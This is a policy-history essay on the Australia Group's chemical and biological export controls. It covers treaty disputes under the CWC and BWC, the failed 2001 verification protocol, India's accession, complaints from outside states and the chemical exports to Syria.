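In December 2011 the Conference adopted a decision titled *Components of an Agreed Framework for the Full Implementation of Article XI*. It deals largely with training, laboratory skills, the safe management of chemicals and contacts between scientists. These are useful to states with small chemical industries, and everyone could agree on them. The decision did not settle whether one party may require licences for sales to another, and no participant gave up its controls because of it.

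The dispute has become harder to follow because governments also use Article XI to complain about sanctions. Cuba and Iran cite it to object to American measures that cut off far more than chemicals. A hospital or factory in Iran may be unable to buy a reagent because a licensing office refused the sale, a bank would not handle the payment, or the supplier decided that Iranian orders were not worth the trouble. Without figures on refusals, neither side can show how much of the harm comes from the Group's controls.

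Meanwhile, some of the critics have brought their own laws into line with the Group's controls. In a debate on weapons of mass destruction, Pakistan described its export controls as "fully harmonized with international standards including the Australia Group". Pakistan may still hold its view of Article XI, since a state can regard the lists as technically sound, and want to reassure its suppliers, while objecting to controls on sales to itself. But Pakistan's own exporters now need licences too, which makes it harder to argue that licensing as such violates the treaty.

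The parties had chances to settle the matter at the review conferences they hold about every five years. The 2018 and 2023 conferences ended without an agreed final report, mainly because of disputes over Syria. The Group was still revising its lists in 2026.

The International Court of Justice could in principle decide what "incompatible" and "necessary" mean. Under Article XIV of the CWC, two parties in a dispute may take it to the court if both consent. The OPCW's Conference or Executive Council may also ask the court for an advisory opinion, with the UN General Assembly's permission. No case about the Group's controls has reached the court.

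## The Biological Weapons Convention and the dispute over technology transfer

The Australia Group predates the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the BWC had been in force for more than fifteen years when the Group's participants adopted common controls on pathogens and biological equipment in the early 1990s. At about the same time, the BWC's parties began trying to add the verification that its negotiators had left out in 1972. They are still trying, and they have argued about export controls for most of that time.

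### Articles III and X

Article III of the BWC bars each party from transferring banned agents, toxins, weapons or equipment "to any recipient whatsoever, directly or indirectly", and from helping any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire them. Under Article X, the parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for the peaceful use of biology, and they have a right to take part in it. They must also carry out the treaty without hampering one another's economic or technological development.

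The same goods can fall under either Article III or Article X. Article I bans agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, so the ban depends largely on what someone intends to do with them. Article X protects trade such as the sale of a fermenter to a vaccine factory, while Article III forbids selling an identical fermenter to a weapons plant.

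The Group's participants rely on Article III of the BWC, which the Australia Group describes as obliging parties to prevent the transfer of materials that "might assist" the manufacture of biological weapons. That description is broader than the treaty's text, which forbids a party to transfer banned items or to assist a weapons programme but does not mention materials that might help. The CWC separately requires parties to ensure that toxic chemicals are transferred only for permitted purposes. The nearest provision in the BWC, Article IV, requires each party to prevent the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention of the weapons on its territory, but does not mention transfers. Still, a government that did not check its firms' customers could hardly be sure that it was not assisting a weapons programme, and Article III's ban on transfers to "any recipient" covers other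 parties to the treaty.

The Non-Aligned Movement relies on Article X, but the article's phrase "fullest possible" is open to interpretation, and it protects trade only "in accordance with the provisions of the Convention", which include Article III. Shearer, Vahey and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University, point out that because the treaty has no protocol or institution behind it, each party decides for itself what Article X requires.

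The parties' review conferences, held about every five years, have not settled the dispute either. Both sides could cite the 2011 conference, which called for effective national export controls to implement Article III but also repeated that parties should not use the article to restrict transfers for peaceful purposes.

In the similar dispute over Article XI of the CWC, critics of export controls can point out that OPCW inspectors have visited a buyer's factory. The BWC has no inspectors to check buyers of biological equipment, so a supplier's caution is easier to defend. When BWC parties tried to create inspections, they also had to discuss export controls, because a state that agreed to admit inspectors would expect easier trade in return.

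### The expert study and the Ad Hoc Group

In 1991 the parties asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures from a purely scientific and technical standpoint. According to American fact sheets reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy, the group met four times between March 1992 and September 1993. The experts first identified 21 possible measures. Some would be carried out off site, such as exchanging data or monitoring published information, and others on site, such as inspections and continuous monitoring. The experts then defined each measure, listed what it could and could not do, and judged it against six criteria.

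The experts concluded that no single measure could reliably distinguish a banned activity from a permitted one, but that some measures would work better together and several could help to strengthen the treaty. They also recorded a concern that any scheme should protect commercial secrets and national security. Both the technical doubt and the concern about secrets were raised again in 2001 as reasons for rejecting the protocol.

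A special conference in September 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all parties, to draft a legally binding instrument. It divided the work among four "Friends of the Chair", diplomats who each led the talks on one subject. One subject was Article X and technology transfer. All the parties had thus agreed to include the matter in a negotiation about inspections, so the non-aligned states did not have to force it in.

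Robert Mathews, the Australian scientist who worked on both the Group's first list and the CWC's schedules, also advised Australia's delegation in these talks. *Reflections of a negotiator on the BTWC Ad Hoc Group*, The Trench's introduction to his history of the talks, describes the optimism at the start. The CWC had just shown that a treaty could ban a whole class of weapons and verify the ban, and many in the field wanted to use its inspection rules as a model. When the Ad Hoc Group began work in January 1995, some negotiators thought they might finish before the review conference in late 1996.

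They missed that date by a long way. The group held only two substantive two-week meetings in each of its first two years. The BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) had 38 new working papers to consider at its session that March, and they covered every part of its mandate.

### What each side wanted on exports

Brockmann writes that the Australia Group became a major point of contention in the protocol talks after it expanded to biological weapons. Non-aligned states made two main demands. They wanted a multilateral procedure for reviewing export refusals, so that a government whose laboratory had been denied a fermenter could require the supplier to justify the refusal to the other parties. They also wanted parties to stop restricting trade with one another outside the treaty's own rules, which would have ended the Group's controls on exports to most of the world.

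A review procedure would have given the buyer's own government a hearing, which the Group's guidelines do not provide.

The participants answered that each government must keep the final decision on its exports because Article III makes it responsible for what it supplies. They also had a practical reason, because a government defending a refusal before all the parties might have to reveal secret intelligence to the state it suspected. But that secrecy also protects refusals that are mistaken or commercially motivated, and the participants offered no other way to detect those.

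In their October 1996 statement on the importance of export controls, also reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy, the Australia Group's members strongly supported the effort to develop agreed procedures for "verifying compliance" with the BWC. They wanted both verification and export controls, whereas many of their critics would accept more verification only with fewer controls.

By early 2001 the negotiators had a long draft full of disputed wording in square brackets. The chair, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, then circulated a complete text with his own compromises. Under his text, parties would declare certain facilities, such as vaccine plants and biodefence laboratories, and accept a limited number of visits to them. They could also call for an investigation if they suspected a violation.

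The export provisions of Tóth's text required parties to review their national rules on transfers and report on them. They also provided for a committee to promote scientific cooperation, and allowed a government unhappy about a refused export to ask for consultations. They neither created a body that could overturn a refusal nor required the Australia Group to disband, so the group's participants would have kept what mattered most to them. The non-aligned states would have gained a way to raise complaints and a promise of more cooperation, which was well short of what they had asked for.

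### Why the protocol failed

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support Tóth's text, even with changes. He argued that the protocol would not make it easier to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The talks needed consensus, and they stopped in August.

This objection centred on inspections. A state could hide a small biological weapons programme in an ordinary laboratory, so the Americans doubted that visits to declared sites would catch it. The same visits might expose the work of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories, which were among the largest in the world. The United States therefore expected to bear much of the burden of a system that it thought a cheat could evade. Supporters of the protocol replied that visits would at least make cheating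 riskier and help establish what normal activity looked like. Both sides could cite VEREX's findings in support of their case.

Export controls were also part of the American case against the protocol, but a less prominent part. In a speech in Tokyo in August 2002, John Bolton, the State Department official responsible for arms control, gave three reasons for the rejection: traditional arms control would not work for biological weapons, the protocol would have compromised secrets, and proliferators would have used it to undermine export control arrangements. Tóth's text left licensing decisions to national governments, so Bolton was presumably worried about how states would use the consultations and the committee over time.

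The transfer dispute probably did not end the talks. The United States had ruled out the text "even with changes", so a better compromise on exports would not have brought it back. The dispute did take up scarce negotiating time, and several non-aligned states were unhappy that Tóth's text left the Australia Group's controls in place. Any of them might have blocked the protocol later, but the American decision came before they had to choose, so it is impossible to know whether the dispute alone would have defeated the protocol.

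### The working group since 2022

For two decades after 2001, the parties held regular meetings but did not negotiate on verification. At the Ninth Review Conference, in 2022, they created a working group with a mandate to develop measures to strengthen the treaty, "including possible legally binding measures" (quoted in Littlewood and Lentzos 2024). The group's seven topics include cooperation under Article X, compliance and verification, and national implementation.

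States at the 2022 conference also wanted two permanent mechanisms, one to review scientific developments and one to support international cooperation. According to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), neither can start until the group has recommended how to set it up.

The working group has come close to agreement more than once. In December 2024 a single state undid much of that year's progress on the last evening. A year later the group again ran out of time and scheduled an extra session for February 2026 (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). By then, according to CBW Events (2026), there was a clear consensus that the next review conference, in 2027, should set up an open-ended working group on compliance and verification. The parties would then be agreeing to discuss verification 26 years after they gave up on a nearly complete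 protocol.

The most detailed account of the latest round is CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, who follows these meetings for non-governmental groups. The session took place in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026. Delegates work from a colour-coded draft, with green for wording they have agreed formally and yellow for wording agreed only in informal talks. By the end of the week, 93.5 per cent of the text was green or yellow. But the agreement is provisional, so no state has to stand by the paragraphs it accepted if the report as a whole fails.

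The cooperation mechanism would have a small steering group, a larger advisory group and a trust fund. In the August session, India reminded delegates that they had first planned to pay for the fund through compulsory contributions and had switched to voluntary ones to seek consensus. The Netherlands wanted the fund to accept money from donors that are not parties to the treaty, such as the EU, and warned that it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not. The next day, the United States objected to text that would allow such donors. A developing state may therefore end up with little money for cooperation and no easier access to equipment.

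The negotiators made better progress on what the proposed verification group would discuss. A Dutch diplomat drafted new wording that followed the structure of Article I, and delegates accepted almost all of it. They did not settle whether any resulting arrangements could be legally binding, which the United States had questioned. India wanted any verification to apply to all parties in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner".

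### Article X in August 2026

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists transfer controls among the issues that remained "deeply contested" after the August session. Transfer controls fall under the subject of unilateral coercive measures, which Guthrie thinks is probably the hardest before the working group. The term mainly means economic and trade sanctions, but delegates also use this part of the talks to argue about refused export licences. The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, asked India and Norway to look for a compromise. Both belong to the Australia Group, although India had long been one of its critics.

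On the last morning the two produced a paragraph recalling what earlier review conferences had said about restrictions on transfers. Delegates agreed to its opening and agreed that parties should implement the treaty without hampering one another's economic or technological development. They could not agree on whether to call on parties to keep their national rules on transfers consistent with the treaty, "including inter alia Article X".

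According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript of the meeting, the United States objected that naming Article X without Articles III or VII would unbalance the text. Article VII concerns help for a state attacked with biological weapons. France, Germany and Japan also wanted to refer only to the convention as a whole. Iran, Cuba and Belarus wanted to keep Article X because the section was about cooperation. India said that "inter alia" already implied other articles, and that everyone in the small negotiating room had been able to accept the wording. South Korea was willing to consider the reference to Article X but opposed a bracketed mention of export control systems.

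The wording matters because governments could quote it later. If the sentence mentions Article X, the government of a refused buyer could argue that all the parties had agreed to test licensing rules against that article's promise of exchange. A supplier could answer, if the reference is left out, that Article III is equally part of the convention.

In the afternoon, delegates disagreed over whether the advisory group "may", "should" or "will" report on cooperation under Article X. According to the United Nations transcript, the United States and Germany asked for "may" and Iran asked for the strongest version. Cuba wanted the text to mention "obstacles" to cooperation instead of "challenges". A routine report listing obstacles would give importing states a regular chance to complain about refusals, though it would be a much weaker form of the review that non-aligned states had sought in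 the 1990s.

India named the states that had negotiated this text in the small room. The United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany were on one side, and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China were on the other. Only the first five participate in the Australia Group.

The same division appears at the UN General Assembly, which adopted three resolutions sponsored by China on "peaceful uses" of technology, in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Many states understood them as criticism of the export control groups, and Brockmann finds that no Australia Group participant voted for any of them. Since 2014, the Group has tried to address the complaint by offering to help other states write and maintain export controls. It has registered this offer as assistance under Article X, though a government that wants to buy equipment may see little benefit in it.

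UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists 7 to 11 December 2026 for the last session, so in early December the outcome is still open. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Guthrie reports that some individual delegates were already wondering about using another forum. He suggests the Geneva Protocol, where nobody would have to balance scientific advice against cooperation because it has no equivalent of Article X.

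### Whether the Group weakened the will for a stronger treaty

A working supplier arrangement could in theory make a treaty harder to finish. Suppliers who can already refuse suspicious orders lose less if the talks fail. Buyers who resent the refusals may refuse to agree to inspections until suppliers drop the controls. Suppliers might also reject a treaty because they think it would weaken an arrangement they trust, which was roughly Bolton's third reason.

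There is little sign that the Group made its participants indifferent to verification. In 2001 the EU states and most other American allies wanted to go on negotiating a protocol, even though every participant had the same control lists and the same assurances about undercutting. If the controls had made a protocol seem unnecessary, more participants should have been glad to see it fail. Their 1996 statement in favour of verification is only weak evidence, since supporting a protocol required nothing of them while it was years away.

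The United States had belonged to the Group since 1985, yet it helped to negotiate and then ratified the CWC, which has much more intrusive inspections than Tóth's text proposed. American views of the Group cannot explain why the United States accepted the CWC and rejected Tóth's text. A better explanation is its belief that inspectors could find chemical weapons more easily than biological ones. The BWC also lacked verification long before any participant in the Group controlled exports of fermenters.

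In June 2002, less than a year after the protocol failed, the participants adopted new guidelines and stricter biological controls. They presented the changes as a response to terrorism, after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. They might well have made these changes even if the protocol had succeeded, so the timing alone does not show that governments turned to export controls because the protocol had failed.

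The evidence that the controls make outsiders less willing to agree is stronger. States outside the Group have raised transfers in every serious attempt to strengthen the BWC, and in August 2026 the subject was still unresolved, although most of the text on verification was settled. But the Group accounts for only part of the resistance. Iran and Cuba also object to American sanctions, which would continue if the Group dissolved. Its participants would also keep their national licensing laws, and Security Council resolution 1540 requires every state to have export controls of some kind. Russia, which has its own export controls, has also objected in recent sessions, and several of its objections in August concerned consensus and the powers of annual meetings, not trade.

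Establishing the effect on suppliers would require government records. Papers from the American policy review of 2001 might show whether officials saw the Group as a reason to accept the protocol's failure, or had already made a case against the protocol based on inspections and then added export controls to it. Allied governments' papers would show whether anyone in those governments argued that the Group's control lists were enough. For countries outside the Group, the useful documents would be the instructions that the Iranian, Cuban or Chinese governments gave their delegations, setting out what they would have accepted in return for freer trade.

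The participants could also test the outsiders' position by offering to lift certain biological controls for any party that accepted inspections. In August 1992 they promised to work towards something similar for chemicals, but they did not remove the controls. No participant is publicly known to have made such an offer under the BWC, and after the experience with chemicals, the non-aligned states would have reason to ask that any offer be binding.

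## India: from critic to participant

When India and Norway drafted a compromise on transfers at the BWC talks in August 2026, India was in an unusual position. It had taken part in the Australia Group for more than eight years, but in treaty meetings it still aligns itself with the Non-Aligned Movement, which has led the criticism of the Group. Before it joined, India was among the critics who have long called the Group a club, so its case helps to show how far membership answers that complaint.

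### India's earlier objections

On 25 July 2001, the United States rejected the BWC protocol. At the same meeting that day, India's ambassador, Rakesh Sood, said the chair's text needed only limited adjustments. In *Statement by Ambassador Rakesh Sood* (2001), he wanted the negotiators to "address the issues relating to export controls". He argued that biotechnology had become vital to food and health, and that developing countries that were parties to the treaty needed to be certain of access to it.

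India objected to rules that a few suppliers wrote among themselves, not to export controls as such. Joshi writes in *India's Position on BTWC* that India wanted a "fair, transparent and multilateral" mechanism inside the organisation that the protocol would have created. All the parties would have negotiated binding guidelines, and each would have backed them up with national controls.

India also joined China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Mexico and Pakistan in signing a working paper on refused transfers. It suggested remedies for a party that a supplier had turned down on inconsistent grounds. The party could ask the supplier's government to explain, the organisation's director-general could ask on its behalf, or a panel could take up the dispute. As a last resort, the party could invoke Article V of the BWC, under which parties consult one another about problems. Of the seven signatories,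 only India and Mexico have since joined the Group.

Indian analysts described the complaint in harsher terms. Nayan (2008) recalled in *Australia Group* that people saw the Group as a club of Western countries that had formed similar clubs "to throttle economic development of third world countries". One such club was COCOM, through which Western governments restricted high-technology trade with communist states during the Cold War. India also had direct experience of supplier groups, since several governments had set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, after India's 1974 nuclear test.

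### How India joined

India changed course as part of a wider agreement with the United States. After a joint statement in July 2005, India adopted the control lists of the nuclear and missile arrangements, according to *Biological Weapons Export Controls in India* from IDSA, a defence think tank in New Delhi. Also in 2005, India passed a weapons of mass destruction law with graded penalties.

In November 2010 President Barack Obama endorsed India for membership of all four export control arrangements, in a joint statement with Prime Minister Manmohan Singh. India committed to adopting their requirements in full. IDSA's *Indian Chemical Export Controls System and the Australia Group* records that France later supported India as well, and that a team from the Group visited India in April 2011. In November 2013 Australia promised to back India in all the major arrangements, according to the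 Australian Minister for Foreign Affairs' *Australia will support India's membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2013).

India joined the Australia Group on 19 January 2018, more than seven years after the American endorsement. Participants had expressed "very strong support" for India at their June 2017 plenary and reached consensus between meetings, according to the Group's announcement (Australia Group, 2018). Soon after the American endorsement, the IDSA commentary had argued that India already met almost all the criteria, and had expected the Group to be the first of the four to admit it. But India entered the missile arrangement in June 2016 and the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017, the Arms Control Association reported. The wait may have come from work on India's list, participants who needed persuading, or both.

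### What India changed and what it gained

India already licensed many sensitive exports through its own control list, SCOMET. To join, it had to control every item on the Group's lists. IDSA expected this to require expanding the SCOMET category for biological agents and updating it whenever participants revised the Group's lists. India also had to keep other governments' information confidential and set up a system for notifying them when it refused an export licence. Chemicals were the largest category of India's dual-use exports, so the new duties probably affected much of its industry.

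In return, India gained a say in every change to the lists and access to the confidential exchanges. Because participants decide by consensus, India can also block any later applicant, including Pakistan, which has aligned its own controls with the Group's.

The Wire reported that India's foreign ministry also hoped other governments would take the country's new credentials into account when they considered its application to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had stalled largely because China opposed it. India had still not joined the group by 2025. In a speech that year, published by the Embassy of India, Kathmandu, an Indian official listed membership of only three arrangements, not including the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

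The gain in trade is harder to establish. Membership may reassure foreign biotechnology companies that want to work with Indian partners, as IDSA suggested. But the EU's standing authorisation for exports of listed items to trusted destinations does not cover India, so a firm in Mumbai may notice little difference when it orders a fermenter from Germany.

When India's foreign ministry said that joining the Group would make the world more secure, Kumar objected in *India in Australia Group* that this sounded as if India had been responsible for proliferation. His objection is fair with regard to government policy, but a company in Bombay supplied equipment to Libya's weapons programme while India was outside the Group. A licensing system that covers the Group's equipment list gives Indian officials a better chance of stopping such a sale.

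### India in treaty meetings since 2018

India has spoken more warmly of export controls since it joined the Australia Group, but its main demands have changed little. In December 2018, eleven months after joining, it submitted a paper with the United States on strengthening Article III of the BWC, the ban on transfers. In *Statement by Ambassador (Dr.) Pankaj Sharma* (2018), India called effective national export controls "important tools" against misuse and terrorism. It also associated itself with the Non-Aligned Movement's statement, asked for a protocol covering the whole treaty, and insisted on full implementation of Article X, which promises exchange for peaceful purposes.

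Three years later, Brazil proposed a multilateral export control regime for the BWC. Sharma (2021) supported the idea in *Statement delivered by Ambassador (Dr.) Pankaj Sharma* because India saw "great value in export control regimes", but he wanted the new regime to be part of a legally binding protocol. India had asked for almost the same thing twenty years earlier, when it was still outside the Group.

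At a BWC meeting on national implementation, the Permanent Mission of India cited Australia Group membership as one of the ways India prevents unauthorised trade in biological materials. India has also begun training officials from other countries in trade controls, first from the Asia-Pacific region and then from Africa.

India abstained on all three of China's UN resolutions about peaceful uses of technology, according to Brockmann. Argentina, another participant from outside Europe, abstained on the first two and voted against the third. By abstaining, India avoided both endorsing an attack on a group it belongs to and voting against a complaint it had often made itself.

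India does not defend everything the Group does, even as a member. Participants can reasonably point out that India did not have to give up its views on Article X to join. Critics can reply that India's views have not changed the Group much, since participants still offer no multilateral review of export refusals.

### Members choose members

A country that wants to join first sends the chair an expression of interest. Participants then decide whether to open formal proceedings. If they do, the country submits details of its laws and policy, participants question it, and all of them must agree to admit it. The Australia Group's *Membership* states that "no exceptions or exemptions are made" to the criteria. But it also says the criteria "include, but are not limited to" those it names, so an applicant can meet every published criterion and still be turned away.

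One of those criteria requires an applicant to manufacture, export or tranship controlled items. Brockmann interprets this as a way of limiting participation to states that would have to apply the controls in practice. It also excludes the countries with the most to complain about, because those that only buy fermenters and chemicals are affected by the controls but cannot qualify for a say in them.

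In September 1993, the editorial *The Australia Group and the Chemical Weapons Convention* described the Group's membership as a "serious political liability". The figures below count only states and come from the participant list the Group published in June 1993 and from its current membership.

| Region | June 1993 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Western and southern Europe, including Cyprus and Turkey | 18 | 21 |
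| Central and eastern Europe | 1 | 12 |
| United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | 4 | 4 |
| Asia | 1 | 3 |
| Latin America | 1 | 2 |
| Africa | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 42 |

The Australia Group (2025) describes its members as coming "from different regions", which is true but overstates their geographic spread. Of the 17 states added since June 1993, 14 are in the two European rows, and many of them joined the EU at around the same time. Only South Korea, Mexico and India are from elsewhere. If eastern Europe counts as a separate region, as it did in the editorial, the Group is much less Western than it was. A government in Africa or the Middle East would see much less change.

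African governments may share the aims of the controls even though none belongs to the group. At the 1996 BWC review conference, South Africa's delegate said his country was legally and morally bound to keep biological technology from states that wanted weapons, according to the United Nations' *States Parties Cite Urgent Need to Strengthen Biological-Weapons Convention* (1996). He also wanted more transfers for peaceful purposes. India now takes a similar position.

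Participants have a practical reason to choose their members, because they share intelligence about buyers and a member that leaked it could warn a weapons programme. Participants point out that the lists and guidelines are public, and that any government can adopt them or declare itself an adherent without permission. The Group says it contacts about 50 non-participants a year, and it publishes the factors it considers when adding items to the lists.

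Only three states have accepted the Group's offer of formal adherence, first made in 2014. Brockmann suggests that some governments see adherence as second-class membership. It also does not lead automatically to full participation, however well a state performs. Kazakhstan, the first adherent, voted for all three Chinese resolutions, so it evidently still thought the complaints had some basis, even though it followed the Group's rules.

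Publishing the control lists does more to address complaints about the group's secrecy than complaints about its exclusivity. Countries outside the group can see exactly which pumps and toxins need a licence, but they have no say in what is listed. India could get that say only by persuading every participant to admit it, and the United States, France, Germany and Australia worked on its behalf. A smaller exporter with the same laws might not find such support.

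### What a refusal implies

According to the Arms Control Association, states outside the Group complain that participants accuse a country of seeking chemical or biological weapons when they deny it membership. The admission procedure gives some protection against this, because a government that has expressed interest can withdraw quietly before participants formally judge its record. Participants may also refuse a country for ordinary reasons, such as weak customs enforcement or doubts about confidentiality. But since they do not publish their reasons, outsiders are free to assume that the refusal was about weapons.

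Under the guidelines, officials should refuse an export licence only because of concern about weapons, so a refusal implies a more specific suspicion. That suspicion may be about the buyer's government, but it may equally be about a single trading company or a port the goods would pass through. Participants stress that they license exports case by case and do not ban trade with any country, which is a good answer when refusals are scattered. But if several governments keep refusing sales to different firms in the same state, its government will reasonably conclude that they suspect the state itself.

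Participants share their refusals confidentially, so the rejected buyer avoids public embarrassment but gets no public chance to clear its name. Other participants will then treat the same order with caution.

### No appeal

A state that has joined both treaties is still not entitled to a hearing when a supplier refuses its order. India, China, Iran and four other states proposed such a hearing in a working paper. Australia Group participants have never accepted this kind of procedure, partly to protect their intelligence.

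The dispute is partly about what counts as evidence. According to the United Nations' record of the 1996 conference, Pakistan's delegate argued that inspections under the BWC should rely only on information collected legitimately, not on espionage. If a review panel had applied that standard to export refusals, suppliers would often have lost, even when their suspicions were correct. In the Rabta case, West Germany's intelligence service would not let even a domestic court use its information.

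A panel could still have checked, without seeing everything, whether the supplier had considered the buyer's explanation or had approved the same sale to a comparable customer elsewhere. These checks would have caught some careless or commercially motivated refusals without exposing an informant. Participants have not offered even this limited review, so the lack of an appeal is the hardest part of the charge for them to answer.

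Since India joined in 2018, its officials have been able to raise a refused export privately with colleagues from other participating governments, though India still has no formal appeal. Those governments also have more reason than before to keep India's goodwill. A refused buyer in Indonesia, which is not a participant, has to rely on its embassy.

### Who bears the cost

The fourth complaint is that poorer importers bear the burden of controls that richer exporters design. Aayushi Sharma (2025) notes that in the BWC working group, Iran, Mozambique and Laos have all raised the need for access to technical resources, and that Laos called access a "legal right" under Article X. A laboratory in a country that makes no fermenters has to buy one abroad, and most long-established suppliers are in participating states, so it has few alternatives if its order is delayed.

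Following the Group's rules also costs money, because a government needs licensing officers, technical experts and customs staff who recognise the goods. In 1996, India's delegate told the United Nations conference that many developing countries, including India, had offices often too overburdened even to submit the BWC's voluntary reports. Two decades later, India could afford a full licensing system, but many smaller states would still struggle to run one.

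Participants answer that the controls barely affect legitimate trade. Adopting the rules may even bring in business. Brockmann refers to a growing body of research suggesting that states with comprehensive controls become more trusted partners in advanced technology. That benefit goes mainly to states that can already afford the system, and it is hard to separate from other reasons investors trust a country.

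An overall refusal rate would only partly test the participants' answer, because it could hide a much higher rate for one country. Suppose a supplier state decides 10,000 applications in a year and refuses 100, or 1 per cent. If 80 of those refusals were among 200 applications from one country's firms, buyers there would face a refusal rate of 40 per cent, while buyers elsewhere would face about 0.2 per cent. The supplier could truthfully say that it refused almost nothing, even as the country truthfully said that it was being singled out. Settling the argument would require figures for refusals by destination, with chemical and biological items counted separately, but participants keep the refusals they exchange confidential.

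Even those figures would not show how much trade the controls prevent. They would leave out orders that manufacturers decline to avoid the paperwork, and purchases that laboratories never ask about because their last order took a year. They would also count some sales as lost even though the buyer later bought the goods from a supplier in another country. Neither side bases its claims about lost trade on a measure that accounts for these problems.

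### China and Iran

China has the industry and treaty memberships an applicant needs, but it controls only some of the Group's listed items, according to the Arms Control Association. To join, it would have to control all of them and then win the consent of every participant, including the United States and India. India could now block a Chinese application, as China has blocked India's application to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

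China has instead led the criticism from outside. Brockmann describes its resolutions as an attack on arrangements whose members select themselves. He attributes the resolutions' wide support to older grievances over sanctions and refused licences, and to competition between China and the United States. China can make much more of what it needs than most of the countries that voted with it, so it probably loses less from the controls than they do.

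China's absence also weakens the Group's controls, since a buyer refused elsewhere can still turn to a Chinese supplier. The Group's representatives held talks with China in 2012 or 2013, which suggests that they saw the problem. Admitting China would bring a major supplier under the no-undercut rule, but it would also give China access to intelligence about illicit buyers and a veto over new controls. Participants that suspect Chinese firms of supplying such buyers would be reluctant to agree.

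Iran's objection has a different history. The first American controls, in March 1984, placed the same restriction on Iran as on Iraq, which had attacked Iran with gas. In 1996, Iran proposed amending the BWC to explicitly forbid the use of biological weapons, and Pakistan and Cuba spoke in favour of considering or adopting such a ban. Iran has consistently demanded both stronger prohibitions and freer trade.

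Suppliers had specific reasons for caution about Iran, such as the pesticide plant that the Dutch government stopped around 1990. A country that has suffered gas attacks may also want the means to retaliate. But such suspicions do not show that every Iranian hospital or factory is a risk, and Iran cannot appeal a refusal to a neutral body.

India overcame suppliers' suspicion because powerful participants wanted closer relations with it. Iran has no comparable sponsor, and any one of the 42 states or the EU could block its application. Iran could declare itself an adherent without anyone's approval, but its firms would still need licences for every listed item, and participants could keep refusing them.

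## Syria: a buyer outside the treaty

Between 1998 and 2012, two participants, Germany and Britain, granted more than 100 licences for exports of listed chemicals to Syria. They did so even though Syria had not joined the CWC and outsiders had long suspected it of holding chemical weapons.

On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack in Damascus killed hundreds of people. Syria joined the treaty within weeks, under threat of American air strikes, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and precursors to the OPCW. Its declaration also lists the states where it obtained goods for the programme, but the treaty keeps that information confidential, so the public record consists of what supplier governments and courts have released, mostly in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium. Suppliers in other countries may have sold Syria as much or more.

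### Goods on no list

British companies sold Syria precursors in bulk in the 1980s. The main source is the *Statement on the Historical Role of UK Companies*, which William Hague made to parliament as foreign secretary on 9 July 2014. He listed several hundred tonnes of dimethyl phosphite in 1983 and several hundred more in 1985, then several hundred tonnes of trimethyl phosphite and a smaller amount of hydrogen fluoride in 1986, the latter through a third country. These chemicals have ordinary uses, such as making plastics and pharmaceuticals. After reviewing its files, the British government judged it likely that Syria had used them to make nerve agents, including sarin.

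Export controls failed here because Britain had not yet listed the chemicals. It added dimethyl phosphite to its 1984 list in July 1985, a month after the Brussels meeting, and the other two in June 1986. Hague gave only the year of each shipment, so it is unclear whether the last ones left before the new rules took effect. He did not suggest that any exporter had broken the law.

The 1983 sale came before the Group existed. The 1986 sales are more awkward for the Group because its participants had already begun meeting to close this kind of gap. Hague said knowledge of the exports to Syria, together with worries about Iraq, had helped prompt tighter controls. Officials therefore knew about at least some of the sales at the time, but parliament got this account 28 years after the last sale.

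The review also found a 2003 sale of ventilation fans. Fans were not on any control list, but the exporter still asked the authorities about the order. Officials considered it under their licensing procedures and found insufficient grounds to refuse. Syria then appears to have diverted the fans to a chemical weapons facility. The Group had adopted its catch-all control the year before, and the exporter had acted responsibly, but officials evidently lacked information about the buyer.

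*Exports of Dual-Use Chemicals to Syria* (Anthony 2014), a SIPRI study of the European cases, describes a similar problem in the Netherlands. In August 2003 American officials warned the Dutch that an unlisted industrial chemical, already on its way to Syria, could help the Syrian missile programme. Belgian customs stopped the shipment but could only delay it, because Belgium had no power to hold an unlisted chemical or to impose an end-use control on a Dutch exporter. Dutch officials had no authority over goods leaving from Belgium. The shipment went ahead even though three participants in the Group knew about it. A later analysis concluded that the evidence would not have justified refusing a licence in any case.

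In 2006 the Dutch security services warned that Syria might also be able to use the chemical in a chemical weapons programme. The Netherlands raised the matter in the Group two years later. Participants did not add the chemical to the common list, mainly because licensing would have had a major impact on a large commercial market, and because a government with information about a particular buyer could always use its catch-all control. But Dutch licensing officers thought the 2006 warning was too general to justify a refusal under the catch-all, and a Dutch company exported about 70 tonnes of the chemical to Syria between 2008 and 2010. No published evidence shows that it reached a weapons plant.

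### Licences granted on a judgement of risk

Germany approved far more sales of listed chemicals to Syria than Britain did. Anthony counts 98 German licences from 1998 onwards, for uses including coating metal, etching glass, fluoridating drinking water and making dental products. German officials used intelligence about the buyers, judged the stated uses plausible and checked whether other participants had refused similar sales. Later reviews found no evidence that the deliveries had contributed to Syria's arsenal.

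A German official who checked other countries' refusals could learn that Britain had turned a buyer down, but not that Britain had approved the buyer's order. A programme that spreads small orders over several countries may therefore receive only approvals. For this reason, Anthony recommends better exchange of information on trade in chemicals.

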